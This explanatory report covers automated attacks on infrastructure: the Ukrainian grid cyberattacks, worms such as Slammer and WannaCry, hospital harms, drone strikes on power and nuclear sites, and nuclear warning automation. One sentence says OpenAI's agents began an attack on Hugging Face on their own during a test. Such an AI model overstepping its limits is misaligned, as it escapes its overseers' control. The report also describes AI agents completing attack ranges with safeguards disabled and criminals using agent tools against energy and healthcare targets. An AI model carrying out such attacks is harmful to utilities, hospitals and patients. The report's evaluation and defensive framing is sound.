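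## Software attacks on power grids and hospitals

A cyberattack reaches its target almost instantly, so automation could speed up nearly all of the attack. Several programs that attack computers have continued attacking without an operator. They do not count as autonomous weapons, but the harm they did is better documented than that of any drone swarm. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid also allow a nearly direct comparison, because people switched off the power in 2015 and a program did so in 2016.

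### Two attacks on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity companies. More than 225,000 customers lost power, according to ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016). ICS-CERT was the US government's team for industrial control systems, the computers that operate equipment such as breakers, pumps and turbines. The intruders had spent months inside the companies' networks, according to eWeek's *Hackers infiltrated Ukrainian power grid months before cyber attack*. They also erased data to slow the investigation. The outages lasted up to six hours, according to SecurityWeek. They ended largely because staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand.

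On 17 December 2016, malware called Industroyer, or CrashOverride, opened the breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv. It only sent commands that people had sent themselves in an attack a year earlier. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019), a paper for the Virus Bulletin security conference, describes this as the first time malware had disrupted a grid "semi-autonomously". The attackers had chosen the substation and set up the program in advance, so the attack was still human-directed by the test that governments apply to weapons.

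| | December 2015 | December 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who opened the breakers | People, remotely | Industroyer |
| Preparation | Months | Months, according to Ukrainian investigators |
| Where | At least 27 substations of three distribution companies | One transmission substation |
| Power lost | More than 225,000 customers | About 200 megawatts, a fifth of Kyiv's consumption |
| Length of outage | Up to six hours | About one hour |
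| What failed | Intruders could not stop staff restoring power by hand | Program failed to disable safety equipment |

The 2016 figures come from OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes from a Munich university, and nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the customers affected. This makes it hard to say which attack was worse. The 2015 attack lasted longer, but Ukraine's energy ministry put the electricity that customers went without that day at only 73 megawatt-hours, compared with 200 megawatt-hours in 2016 (200 megawatts for an hour). The difference probably has little to do with automation, since a transmission substation carries far more power than a local one.

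Industroyer saved its operators very little time. In 2015, the manual attacks on the three companies began within about half an hour of one another. If preparation took six months, or roughly 4,400 hours, a program that saves an hour of switching shortens the whole attack by about 0.02%.

A programming error also stopped Industroyer from carrying out the most dangerous part of the attack. Dragos, an American industrial security company, later concluded that the program was meant to cause the blackout and then disable protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when a fault occurs. Engineers hurrying to restore power would then have done so without that protection, and the surge might have wrecked equipment that takes months to replace. A human operator might have noticed that the relays were still working and tried again, but Industroyer had no instructions for that case.

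One advantage of a program over a team of operators is that its owners can reuse it. Dragos' 2017 report *CRASHOVERRIDE* warned that Industroyer's developers had built it as a framework for attacking other countries' grids. The only publicly known reuse was in April 2022, again against Ukraine. Defenders found the new version before it could cut power to an estimated two million people.

### Programs that spread by themselves

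Industroyer stayed on the systems where its operators installed it. A worm, by contrast, copies itself from one computer to the next, so the people who write it do not need to choose or even know about most of its victims.

The Slammer worm appeared shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. It infected at least 75,000, which is a little over 16 doublings from a single machine:

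log₂(75,000) ≈ 16.2, and 16.2 × 8.5 seconds ≈ 138 seconds

At its initial rate, Slammer would therefore have completed this growth in less than two and a half minutes, but it slowed after about three minutes because it had filled the network connections it was spreading through. Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed ten hours for the same growth, so people could have responded in that time. *Inside the Slammer Worm* describes human response to Slammer as ineffective.

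Traffic from the Slammer worm knocked out cash machines and an emergency call centre near Seattle, although the worm carried no instructions to damage anything. It also got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, where it disabled a display of safety readings for nearly five hours. The reactor had been shut down for almost a year and older analogue instruments still worked, so the public was in no danger. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited six months earlier.

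WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded payment, did more damage. On 12 May 2017 it affected over 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. An intruder who broke into one computer an hour would need about 100 working years to reach that many. HFMA's *Cyber attack hit more than a third of trusts* reports that the worm affected 81 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, in England's National Health Service (NHS) and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS was not the specific target. Five emergency departments had to turn some patients away. The NHS confirmed at least 6,900 cancelled appointments, according to the BBC's *NHS 'could have prevented' WannaCry ransomware attack*. It estimated the total at about 19,000.

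Roughly half of the affected trusts were never infected by the worm. They were disrupted because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or had lost contact with trusts that had done so.

A security researcher accidentally stopped WannaCry from spreading that evening. Before locking a computer, the worm tried to contact a web address that did not exist. The researcher registered the address to study the worm, and this turned out to work as a kill switch, though it did not help computers that were already locked. A patch for the weakness WannaCry exploited had been available for two months, but many organisations had not installed it.

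The NotPetya worm, which began spreading in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, had no kill switch. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. The network of one large Ukrainian bank went down in 45 seconds. Within hours the worm had reached companies around the world that did business in Ukraine, including the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion and blamed the Russian military, although the worm also hit Rosneft, Russia's state oil company.

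A worm in effect has a very broad target profile, because it attacks any computer with the weakness it exploits, whoever owns it. NotPetya's creators could choose where to release it but had little control over where it spread. These cases are strong evidence that automation can spread an attack faster and further than people could by hand. Most of the harm was lost data, money and working time.

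### Deaths in hospitals and blackouts

Deaths from a cyberattack on hospitals are difficult to count because some patients would have died anyway. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a normal baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, but activity across the NHS barely changed, probably because other hospitals treated some of their patients. The study found no increase in deaths, though it called mortality a crude measure of harm.

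*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* seems to contradict this. It found that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about seven points higher in 2017. If 100 on that index means the expected number of deaths, as it usually does, a single week's disruption could explain the rise only if deaths that week had been nearly five times the normal number. Ghafur and colleagues would almost certainly have noticed that. More likely, the hospitals that had neglected their computers also had other problems that raised mortality.

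Ransomware attacks aimed at a particular hospital or its network are more likely to cause deaths, because they can disrupt care for weeks. When criminals attacked a San Diego hospital group in 2021, ambulance arrivals at two neighbouring emergency departments rose by about a third, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. A systematic review, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, reports that survival with good brain function among patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital fell from 40% to 4.5% at neighbouring hospitals during an attack. That result is based on fewer than 100 cardiac arrests in all, so chance could account for part of the fall.

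The review also covers a broader study of American hospitals by the health economist Hannah Neprash and her colleagues. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. Deaths among younger patients would add to that number. Individual deaths can rarely be linked clearly to ransomware, but a London hospital trust said in 2025 that a long wait for a blood test, caused by a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier, had contributed to a patient's death.

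Long power cuts have killed people. The blackout of August 2003, which began with an overloaded power line and a software fault rather than an attack, left New York City without electricity for up to 29 hours. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that about 90 more people than usual died there. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to millions of homes in Texas for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm and the grid failure.

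New York's death rate gives a rough estimate of deaths from shorter outages. If each of the 225,000 Ukrainian customers who lost power in 2015 represented 2.5 people, and all of them were without power for six hours, the same rate per person and hour would mean one or two deaths, too few to detect in mortality statistics. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the weather was different and the risk does not rise evenly with time as batteries run down and houses cool. A cyberattack on a grid would have to cut power for days, or over a far larger area, to kill hundreds of people. It would probably have to damage equipment, as Industroyer's developers apparently hoped to do.

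### AI agents in simulated networks

Slammer and WannaCry could each spread only to computers with particular weaknesses. An AI agent can look for whatever weaknesses a network has. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well agents do this in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps.

One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network. AISI estimates that its 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test showed little about its skill with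 industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version then completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six. Both networks were small and undefended, and the agent began with access to them.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved it in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median time at 15.4 hours and the cost at $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over five hours, perhaps for a single fast run. Copies of a model can also work in parallel. Attacking 1,000 companies with networks like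 this one at the same time would cost about $168,000 at the median price.

AISI's test was easier than a real attack in some ways and may have been harder in others. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no person or AI was watching the network and responding, and a mistake in building the network gave the models a better starting position than intended. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. He added that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation or evade a capable security team.

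Zero Energy also has no turbines or breakers. The best recent evidence on industrial equipment comes from Booz Allen, an American contractor that sells cybersecurity services. It had AI models attack an isolated imitation of a factory with real controllers, sensors and a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that the models achieved all eight goals, including moving the arm. In one run, a model went from the edge of the network to acting inside the control area in just over 16 minutes. A person had to approve any physical action beforehand. The models mostly used methods a skilled engineer would know, but did in a single run what had previously taken several specialists days.

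Planning an attack on a real utility seems harder, at least for most models. Frenos, another security company, gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them for attack plans. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that three models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, while the best freely downloadable American model did so in 5.2%. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos said its study did not show that AI could pick targets or carry out attacks without human direction.

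Small chances of failure compound over a long attack. If each of 30 steps works 98% of the time, all 30 work only about 55% of the time. An agent in a simulation can retry a failed step, but a failed command to a real pump may alert the operators or shut down the plant.

### Attacks run largely by AI agents

Criminals and spies already use such agents. In November 2026 the FBI warned about ARTEX, an openly available tool that connects an AI model of the user's choice to programs for breaking into networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that attackers have used it since at least August against targets including energy and healthcare organisations. Some attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. In one campaign in South Korea, attackers stole the personal data of about 67,000 people.

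Sources sometimes disagree about what ARTEX has achieved. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a breach at the customers of a backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* describes only attempts to sign in to them. Both articles summarise the same FBI notice, and the weaker claim of attempted sign-ins is safer to rely on.

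Two weeks later the American cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving tools of this kind, including some at operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes the agency's judgement that the tools let attackers work faster, against more organisations and along more routes at once, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they use. This is close to what Russell predicted for drones, but software costs almost nothing to copy and does not have to be carried by truck.

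The attacks that have come closest to a power grid so far have ended in the theft of information. In July 2026, attackers used up to eight AI agents at a time, each with its own job, in 12 waves of attacks. *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, reports that the attackers got into a nuclear safety regulator and at least seven energy companies and stole data and passwords. In Mexico, an intruder who relied mostly on Anthropic's Claude models identified a water utility's management system as a route to its controls, but Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached them. People chose the purpose of these attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents began the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face themselves during a test.

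Attackers caused physical damage in 2026, but nobody has publicly traced it to AI. They disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-fired power plant for four days. Many of the water systems were small and had internet-accessible controllers with weak or default passwords, so an attacker would hardly need an AI agent to break into them.

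### Whether physical attacks can spread like worms

Specialists in industrial security often argue that no two grids are alike. A worm can infect 75,000 computers because they all run the same program, while an attack on a substation has to fit its breakers, wiring and settings. Both Ukrainian attacks took months to prepare, and the more ambitious one still failed. When intruders tampered with the explosion-prevention system at a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, the system shut the plant down safely.

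The objection is weaker where many sites use the same equipment. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers made refrigerators defrost in hundreds of French supermarkets. Food spoiled. Fires also broke out, according to prosecutors quoted in Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer, said most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates. A French security engineer quoted in Yeni Şafak's *French supermarkets hit by cyberattack on refrigeration systems* thought a 15-year-old could have carried out the attack. There is no public evidence that AI played a part. The attack shows that one shared fault can cause physical harm at hundreds of sites in a night, but transmission grids have protective relays and engineers watching them around the clock, which refrigerators lack.

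AI may also reduce the labour needed to prepare an attack. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, told CBINEWS's source that utilities used to benefit from the obscurity of their equipment, because few attackers understood it. An AI agent can now supply that knowledge on demand. Suppose ten experts need six months, or five person-years, to prepare an attack on one grid. Preparing to attack 20 grids on the same day would take 100 person-years. If agents did 80% of the work, the experts would have to supply only 20 person-years, which previously would have been enough for four grids. This fivefold gain is far smaller than a worm's, because each new grid would still need a person-year of expert labour. Agents would have to do nearly all of the work, including testing the attacks on real equipment, before attacks on grids could spread like NotPetya.

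Robert Lee, who runs Dragos, said in an interview relayed by Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* that the threat was less serious than people like to imagine but worse than most of them realise. His company sells protection against it, so he has no obvious reason to play it down. He thinks defenders could win, but he does not expect them to.

Defenders can automate too, and they have the advantage of being allowed to inspect their own networks. AI can find weaknesses before an attacker does, but organisations are often slow to install patches, as they were before Slammer and WannaCry. The NCSC now advises them to fix weaknesses within hours rather than days. A power company may find that impossible, because it has to test each patch and cannot switch off a substation every time a new one is released.

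Automated responses to an attack in progress are less advanced. An executive at the consultancy Accenture estimated in August 2026 that groups of AI agents able to defend a network on their own might be more than a year away. Such agents would need tighter limits in a hospital or power station than in an office, because the quickest way to contain an intruder is to disconnect the affected machines, which may cause the outage the attacker wanted. NHS trusts caused such outages when they switched off systems that WannaCry had never reached.

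## Drone attacks on power stations, hospitals and nuclear plants

The cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016 cut off power for hours at most, because the equipment still worked and engineers could switch it back on. Since October 2022, Russia has attacked the power system with missiles and drones, which destroy the equipment. It has mostly sent them to coordinates that people chose in advance. These human-directed attacks show how much damage one country can do to another's electricity supply without autonomous weapons.

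### Ukraine's power supply

Before the invasion of February 2022, Ukraine had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of generating capacity that it could turn up or down on demand. According to the International Energy Agency, this fell to 19 GW within a year and to 12 GW after heavy attacks in spring 2024. Some of the loss came from Russia capturing power stations, not from explosives. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant alone accounts for 5.7 GW, or 30% of the first year's loss.

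Repairs then restored some capacity, but strikes destroyed it again. bne IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity* puts capacity at 14 GW in September 2025. At the worst point that winter, Ukraine had 10.5 to 12 GW to meet peak demand of about 18 GW, according to a study summarised in UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. The study counted 5,796 strikes by February 2026, or about four a day if the count starts with the invasion.

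With a shortage of that size, the grid operator has to cut 33% to 42% of peak demand unless it can import power. If it shared the cuts equally and demand stayed at its peak all day, each household would lose power for 8 to 10 hours a day. In practice the cuts vary widely. In September 2024, United Nations human rights monitors warned of outages of 4 to 18 hours a day. Stubbe, Usenko and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from last winter*, found that Ukraine still avoided a system collapse despite the heavy attacks.

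Russia began a new campaign against Ukraine's energy system in late September 2026. On 3 November it attacked substations, transmission lines and power plants in ten regions with ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and two kinds of drone, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026). Three thermal power stations belonging to DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, stopped generating. DTEK restored power to nearly 8 million households that month, though this total probably counts many households more than once.

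The Ukrainian think tank DiXi Group expects electricity shortages this winter even if the attacks do not get worse. Its forecast for mild weather, reported in UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter* (2026), is about 290 hours of shortage between November and March, with a maximum deficit of 2.57 GW. If the attacks intensify, it forecasts 2,464 hours of shortage, or 68% of the period, and a maximum deficit of 5.67 GW. Imports can cover only part of the deficit, because the lines into Ukraine and Moldova together carry at most 2.45 GW. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW*, DiXi's research director says the mild-weather figure leaves out bottlenecks caused by strikes on the substations that serve large cities.

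### Why transformers take so long to replace

Substations matter because they contain large transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again for use. A power station with no working transformer cannot deliver its output. The largest transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build each one for a particular site. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2024 that buyers waited between 80 and 210 weeks for one. Transformers are also full of oil, so a drone with a small warhead can set one on fire.

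If an attacker destroys ten large transformers a month and replacements take two years, the defender will lose 240 before the first replacement arrives. Ukraine has done better because it keeps spares, accepts used equipment from abroad and has built concrete shelters around some transformers. But Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine’s power grid before winter*, reports that repeat strikes now damage equipment before crews finish repairing it.

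Russia seems to choose its targets systematically. According to EMPR's *Russian Drones Massively Attack Energy Facilities in Several Regions, Ukrenergo Says*, journalists obtained part of a Russian document with calculations of how many missiles, drones and bombs it would take to cut off electricity, heating, water and sewage in major cities. The document came from sources in Ukraine's armed forces, who have an interest in publicising it, but the attacks since September fit such a plan.

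### Hospitals

The World Health Organization (WHO) verified 1,940 attacks on health care in Ukraine between Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and August 2024, about two a day and the most it had recorded in any emergency. By February 2025 the total had passed 2,200. The count includes threats and obstruction as well as bombed hospitals. WHO's public database sorts attacks into broad types such as "heavy weapons", so it does not show how many involved drones.

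In July 2024 a missile hit Okhmatdyt, a children's hospital in Kyiv, killing two people there and forcing staff to evacuate hundreds of patients. UN monitors thought Russia had very probably fired the missile, while Russia blamed Ukrainian air defence. In January 2025 a drone attack on a hospital in El Fasher, Sudan, killed about 70 people, according to the WHO's director-general. Hospitals are large buildings at known addresses, so an attacker does not need a weapon that can search for them.

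Power cuts affect far more patients than direct hits on hospitals do. Hospitals have generators, but these need fuel and often supply only the most important equipment. *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity* (Singh, 2026) notes that strikes on the power grid also threaten heating and water, which depend on electric pumps. Patients who use oxygen machines or ventilators at home may have only a battery as backup.

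Nobody has a reliable count of deaths from Ukraine's blackouts. As a rough guess, if ten million Ukrainians lost power for eight hours a day over 100 days, and died at the same rate per person and hour as New Yorkers did in the 2003 blackout, there would be about 3,100 deaths. The true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. Freezing weather makes Ukraine's blackouts more dangerous, but Ukrainians have had years to buy batteries and stoves.

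### Why a reactor needs outside power

A nuclear plant takes electricity from the grid to run its cooling pumps. Operators can stop the chain reaction in a reactor within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the atoms left over from the reaction are radioactive. A standard approximation is

heat ÷ full power ≈ 0.066 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

where t is the number of seconds since shutdown and T the number of seconds the reactor had been running. The table applies it to a reactor like those at Zaporizhzhia, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, after three years of operation. The last column shows how long the remaining heat would take to boil away 100 tonnes of water that is already at boiling point.

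| Time since shutdown | Remaining heat | Time to boil away 100 tonnes of water |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | About 34 megawatts | Under two hours |
| One day | About 15 megawatts | About four hours |
| Four years | About 0.5 megawatts | About five days |

If nobody replaces the cooling water, the fuel eventually overheats, melts and releases radioactive material. Backup diesel generators are meant to prevent this. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, a tsunami then flooded the generators, and three reactors melted down.

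### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces seized Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, early in the war. It stands on the front line and has not supplied electricity to the grid since September 2022. Before the war it had ten outside power lines, but it now depends on one. If each line were out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of all ten being down at once would be about one in ten trillion, compared with one in 20 for a single line. In a war zone, however, one wave of attacks can cut several lines, so their failures are not independent and even ten lines would be much less safe than this calculation suggests.

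In December 2025, the plant lost all outside power for the 12th time, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's statement *Update 333*. The 28th loss was on 25 November 2026. The first 12 outages happened over almost four years of war, and the next 16 in less than one year.

A power outage at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant that began in September 2025 had lasted four weeks when repairs started, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia, Ukraine Agree to Repairs at Zaporizhzhia* (2025). Another lasted 18 days in August and September 2026. In the latest outage, four of the plant's 19 generators started automatically, and staff later switched off two to save fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the plant had diesel for more than ten days. That may not be enough if this outage lasts as long as the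 other two. The IAEA had heard of no new diesel deliveries since March, according to The Insider's *На Запорожской АЭС не хватает дизеля для аварийных генераторов* (2026).

Still, the reactors have been off for so long that the danger builds slowly. Operators stopped all the pumps that remove heat from the reactors and planned to restart them from time to time as the water warmed up. Even if all the generators failed, operators would probably have days to bring in fuel or pump water by other means, provided the fighting allowed it.

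A reactor that was running until the grid failed would leave operators much less time to respond, and Ukraine still operates three nuclear plants. The IAEA's *Update 339* describes a weekend of attacks in which power lines to neighbouring countries disconnected, setting off a cascade of disconnections inside Ukraine. One reactor shut down automatically, others reduced their output, and the Chernobyl site lost all outside power. In November 2026, nuclear regulators from 38 countries warned that Russian strikes on the grid were raising the risk of an accident, according to UNIAN's *Russia has proposed a local ceasefire around the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. The head of Norway's regulator blamed drones that carry more explosives and strike more precisely.

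### The strike on the Chernobyl shelter

At about 2 a.m. on 14 February 2025, a drone hit the New Safe Confinement, the steel arch that covers the reactor destroyed at Chernobyl in 1986. The site's operator provisionally identified the drone as a Shahed, an Iranian-designed model that Russia uses in large numbers (Chornobyl NPP, 2025). Ukraine blames Russia, which denies responsibility.

The drone that hit the arch over Chernobyl's destroyed reactor made a large hole in the roof and started fires that smouldered for more than two weeks, according to the IAEA's *Update 280* (2025). Nobody died, and radiation at the site did not increase. But the IAEA's *Update 331* reports that an inspection later that year found the arch had lost its main safety functions, including its ability to contain radioactive material, though its supporting structure had no permanent damage. The arch cost about €1.5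 billion, while a Shahed drone costs tens of thousands of euros. A single drone can do serious damage to a target like this, so the ability to launch thousands matters less than it does in attacks on crowds.

A nuclear plant cannot explode like an atomic bomb, even when attacked, because its uranium usually contains only 3 to 5% of the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, compared with around 90% in a typical uranium weapon. The explosions at Chernobyl in 1986 destroyed the reactor and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. About 30 people died within months, and a WHO-led study estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people might eventually die of cancer. At Fukushima, the evacuation probably killed far more people than radiation did. An attack on a nuclear plant could make a region uninhabitable for decades, but it would be very unlikely to kill tens of thousands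 of people in a day, as the Hiroshima bomb did.

### Legal protection

The laws of war forbid attacks on hospitals unless the enemy uses them to commit harmful acts, and even then the attacker must normally give a warning. Armed forces may attack a power station only if it contributes effectively to military action, its destruction offers a definite military advantage, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects nuclear power plants more strongly. Even when a plant is a military target, the treaty forbids attacks that could release radiation and cause severe civilian losses, with a narrow exception for plants that directly power military operations.

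These rules have not stopped the strikes. According to a statement published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, Russia's attacks on the grid may seriously violate humanitarian law. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russian figures over earlier attacks on the grid.

### What autonomous weapons would change

Autonomous weapons would add little to attacks on the sites themselves, as with other fixed targets. Choosing power stations and hospitals to attack also takes little labour. If a planner needs ten minutes to check a target and enter its coordinates (an invented figure), ten planners can prepare 480 targets in eight hours. Ukraine's energy ministry counted just over 20 strikes on energy sites in the day up to the 3 November attack. Russia therefore seems to be short of missiles and drones that get past the defences, rather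 than of people to aim them.

Automation could help more drones get through. Ukraine jams satellite navigation, which can send a drone off course. By Ukraine's count, 63 of the 810 drones in the Russian attack of September 2025 got through. If jamming stopped a third of the other 747 (again an invented share), and cameras had let those drones navigate without satellites, up to 312 would have got through. This gain would come from automatic navigation, and the attack is still human-directed if a person selects the building and the drone finds its way there by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. American Tomahawk cruise missiles have used a similar method since the 1980s.

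Letting the weapon choose its targets would create a different danger, because equipment that looks the same can differ greatly in importance. In December 2025 an IAEA team set out to inspect more than ten substations that supply power to Ukraine's nuclear plants. Their transformers look much like any others. A planner with a list of these substations could exclude them, but a drone with a target profile for large transformers could attack them by mistake, even if the army using it wanted to avoid a nuclear accident. Suppose one in ten substations in an area supplies a nuclear plant. If drones attack 20 substations picked at random, there is an 88% chance that they hit at least one that supplies a nuclear plant (1 − 0.9²⁰).

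The army could program the same exceptions into the drones as areas they must not attack. That works as long as each drone can determine its location, but jamming, the main reason for using autonomous weapons, can prevent this. Software could learn to recognise a red cross, or the three orange circles that mark nuclear plants under Protocol I. However, a site without a sign is still protected, and a hospital can lose or regain its protection through what people do inside, which an overhead camera may not show. These safeguards make little difference if the attacker does not care whether it hits protected sites. Russia's human-directed attacks have hit several substations critical to nuclear safety, according to the IAEA's *Update 334*.

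Autonomous weapons would make more difference against the people and vehicles that restore power. Repair crews, fuel tankers and mobile generators move around, so planners cannot enter their coordinates in advance. A loitering munition waiting over a damaged substation could attack whoever came to repair it, prolonging the blackout without destroying another transformer.

The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant already provides a crude example of weapons that stay dangerous during a ceasefire. Russia and Ukraine have agreed to eight local ceasefires so that crews could repair the plant's power connections. For the repair that ended the 18-day outage, people also had to clear mines, which stayed armed even after commanders on both sides had agreed that their soldiers would hold fire (World Nuclear News, *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days*, 2026).

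## Automating nuclear warning and launch

Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, so people have to catch any error beforehand. They do this through nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures that leaders rely on to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Computers have long detected launches and transmitted orders. A few writers want computers to order launches too, and a larger number of officials want them to interpret the evidence of an attack. One order can kill millions of people whether a person or a computer gives it, so the main danger of automation here is that the order could be based on a mistake.

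### From sensor to launch order

American satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and long-range radars then show whether missiles are on their way. If there appears to be a threat, officers at the Pentagon and at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If the threat still seems real, they call a Missile Attack Conference, which includes the president, the only person who can order a launch.

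Lowther and McGiffin's *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) gives flight times of about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and about 15 minutes for one launched from a submarine. It estimates that the president would have at most six minutes to decide, while other estimates are less than ten. The table uses these flight times, but the times for the individual steps are assumptions.

| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
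|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and radars confirm it | 12 min | 5 min |
| Officers assess the threat and reach the president | 4 min | 3 min |
| President decides | 8 min | 2 min |
| Order reaches the crews and their missiles leave | 6 min | 5 min |
| Total | 30 min | 15 min |

Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, once received a false warning of a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The warning made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

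Software can shorten the assessment, but it cannot make a radar detect a missile that is still below the horizon. Removing the president from the decision would save eight minutes in one case and two in the other, but it would also remove the last chance for anyone with authority to question the evidence.

The deadline applies only to weapons the attack could destroy, mainly missiles in silos and bombers on the ground. Submarines at sea could retaliate hours or days later, so a president willing to lose the silos can wait to see whether anything explodes. Launch on warning, the policy of launching before the enemy's warheads land, instead relies entirely on sensors to show that an attack is under way.

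Soviet procedures relied less on warning. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, Podvig (2025) reconstructs them from memoirs, interviews and a few documents. An alarm went up through several command centres to the General Staff, whose duty officer set up a conference call with the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command, which switched on the network for launch orders but did not launch any missiles. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of an attack, usually nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig thinks Russia's basic procedures are probably similar today, although its published doctrine has mentioned launch on warning since 2020.

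### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. A technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

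The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. Officers at two other headquarters, which received data directly from the sensors, noticed these contradictions within a minute, and the threat conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. By then air defence fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off. These details come from a memo by Defence Secretary Harold Brown, which Odom (1979) passed on in *NORAD False Alarm*.

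Brown told President Carter that no American nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but Kimball (2019), an arms control advocate, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, says in a summary that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that a conference had dismissed the attack two minutes earlier. Brown was responsible for the warning system and had a reason to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event.

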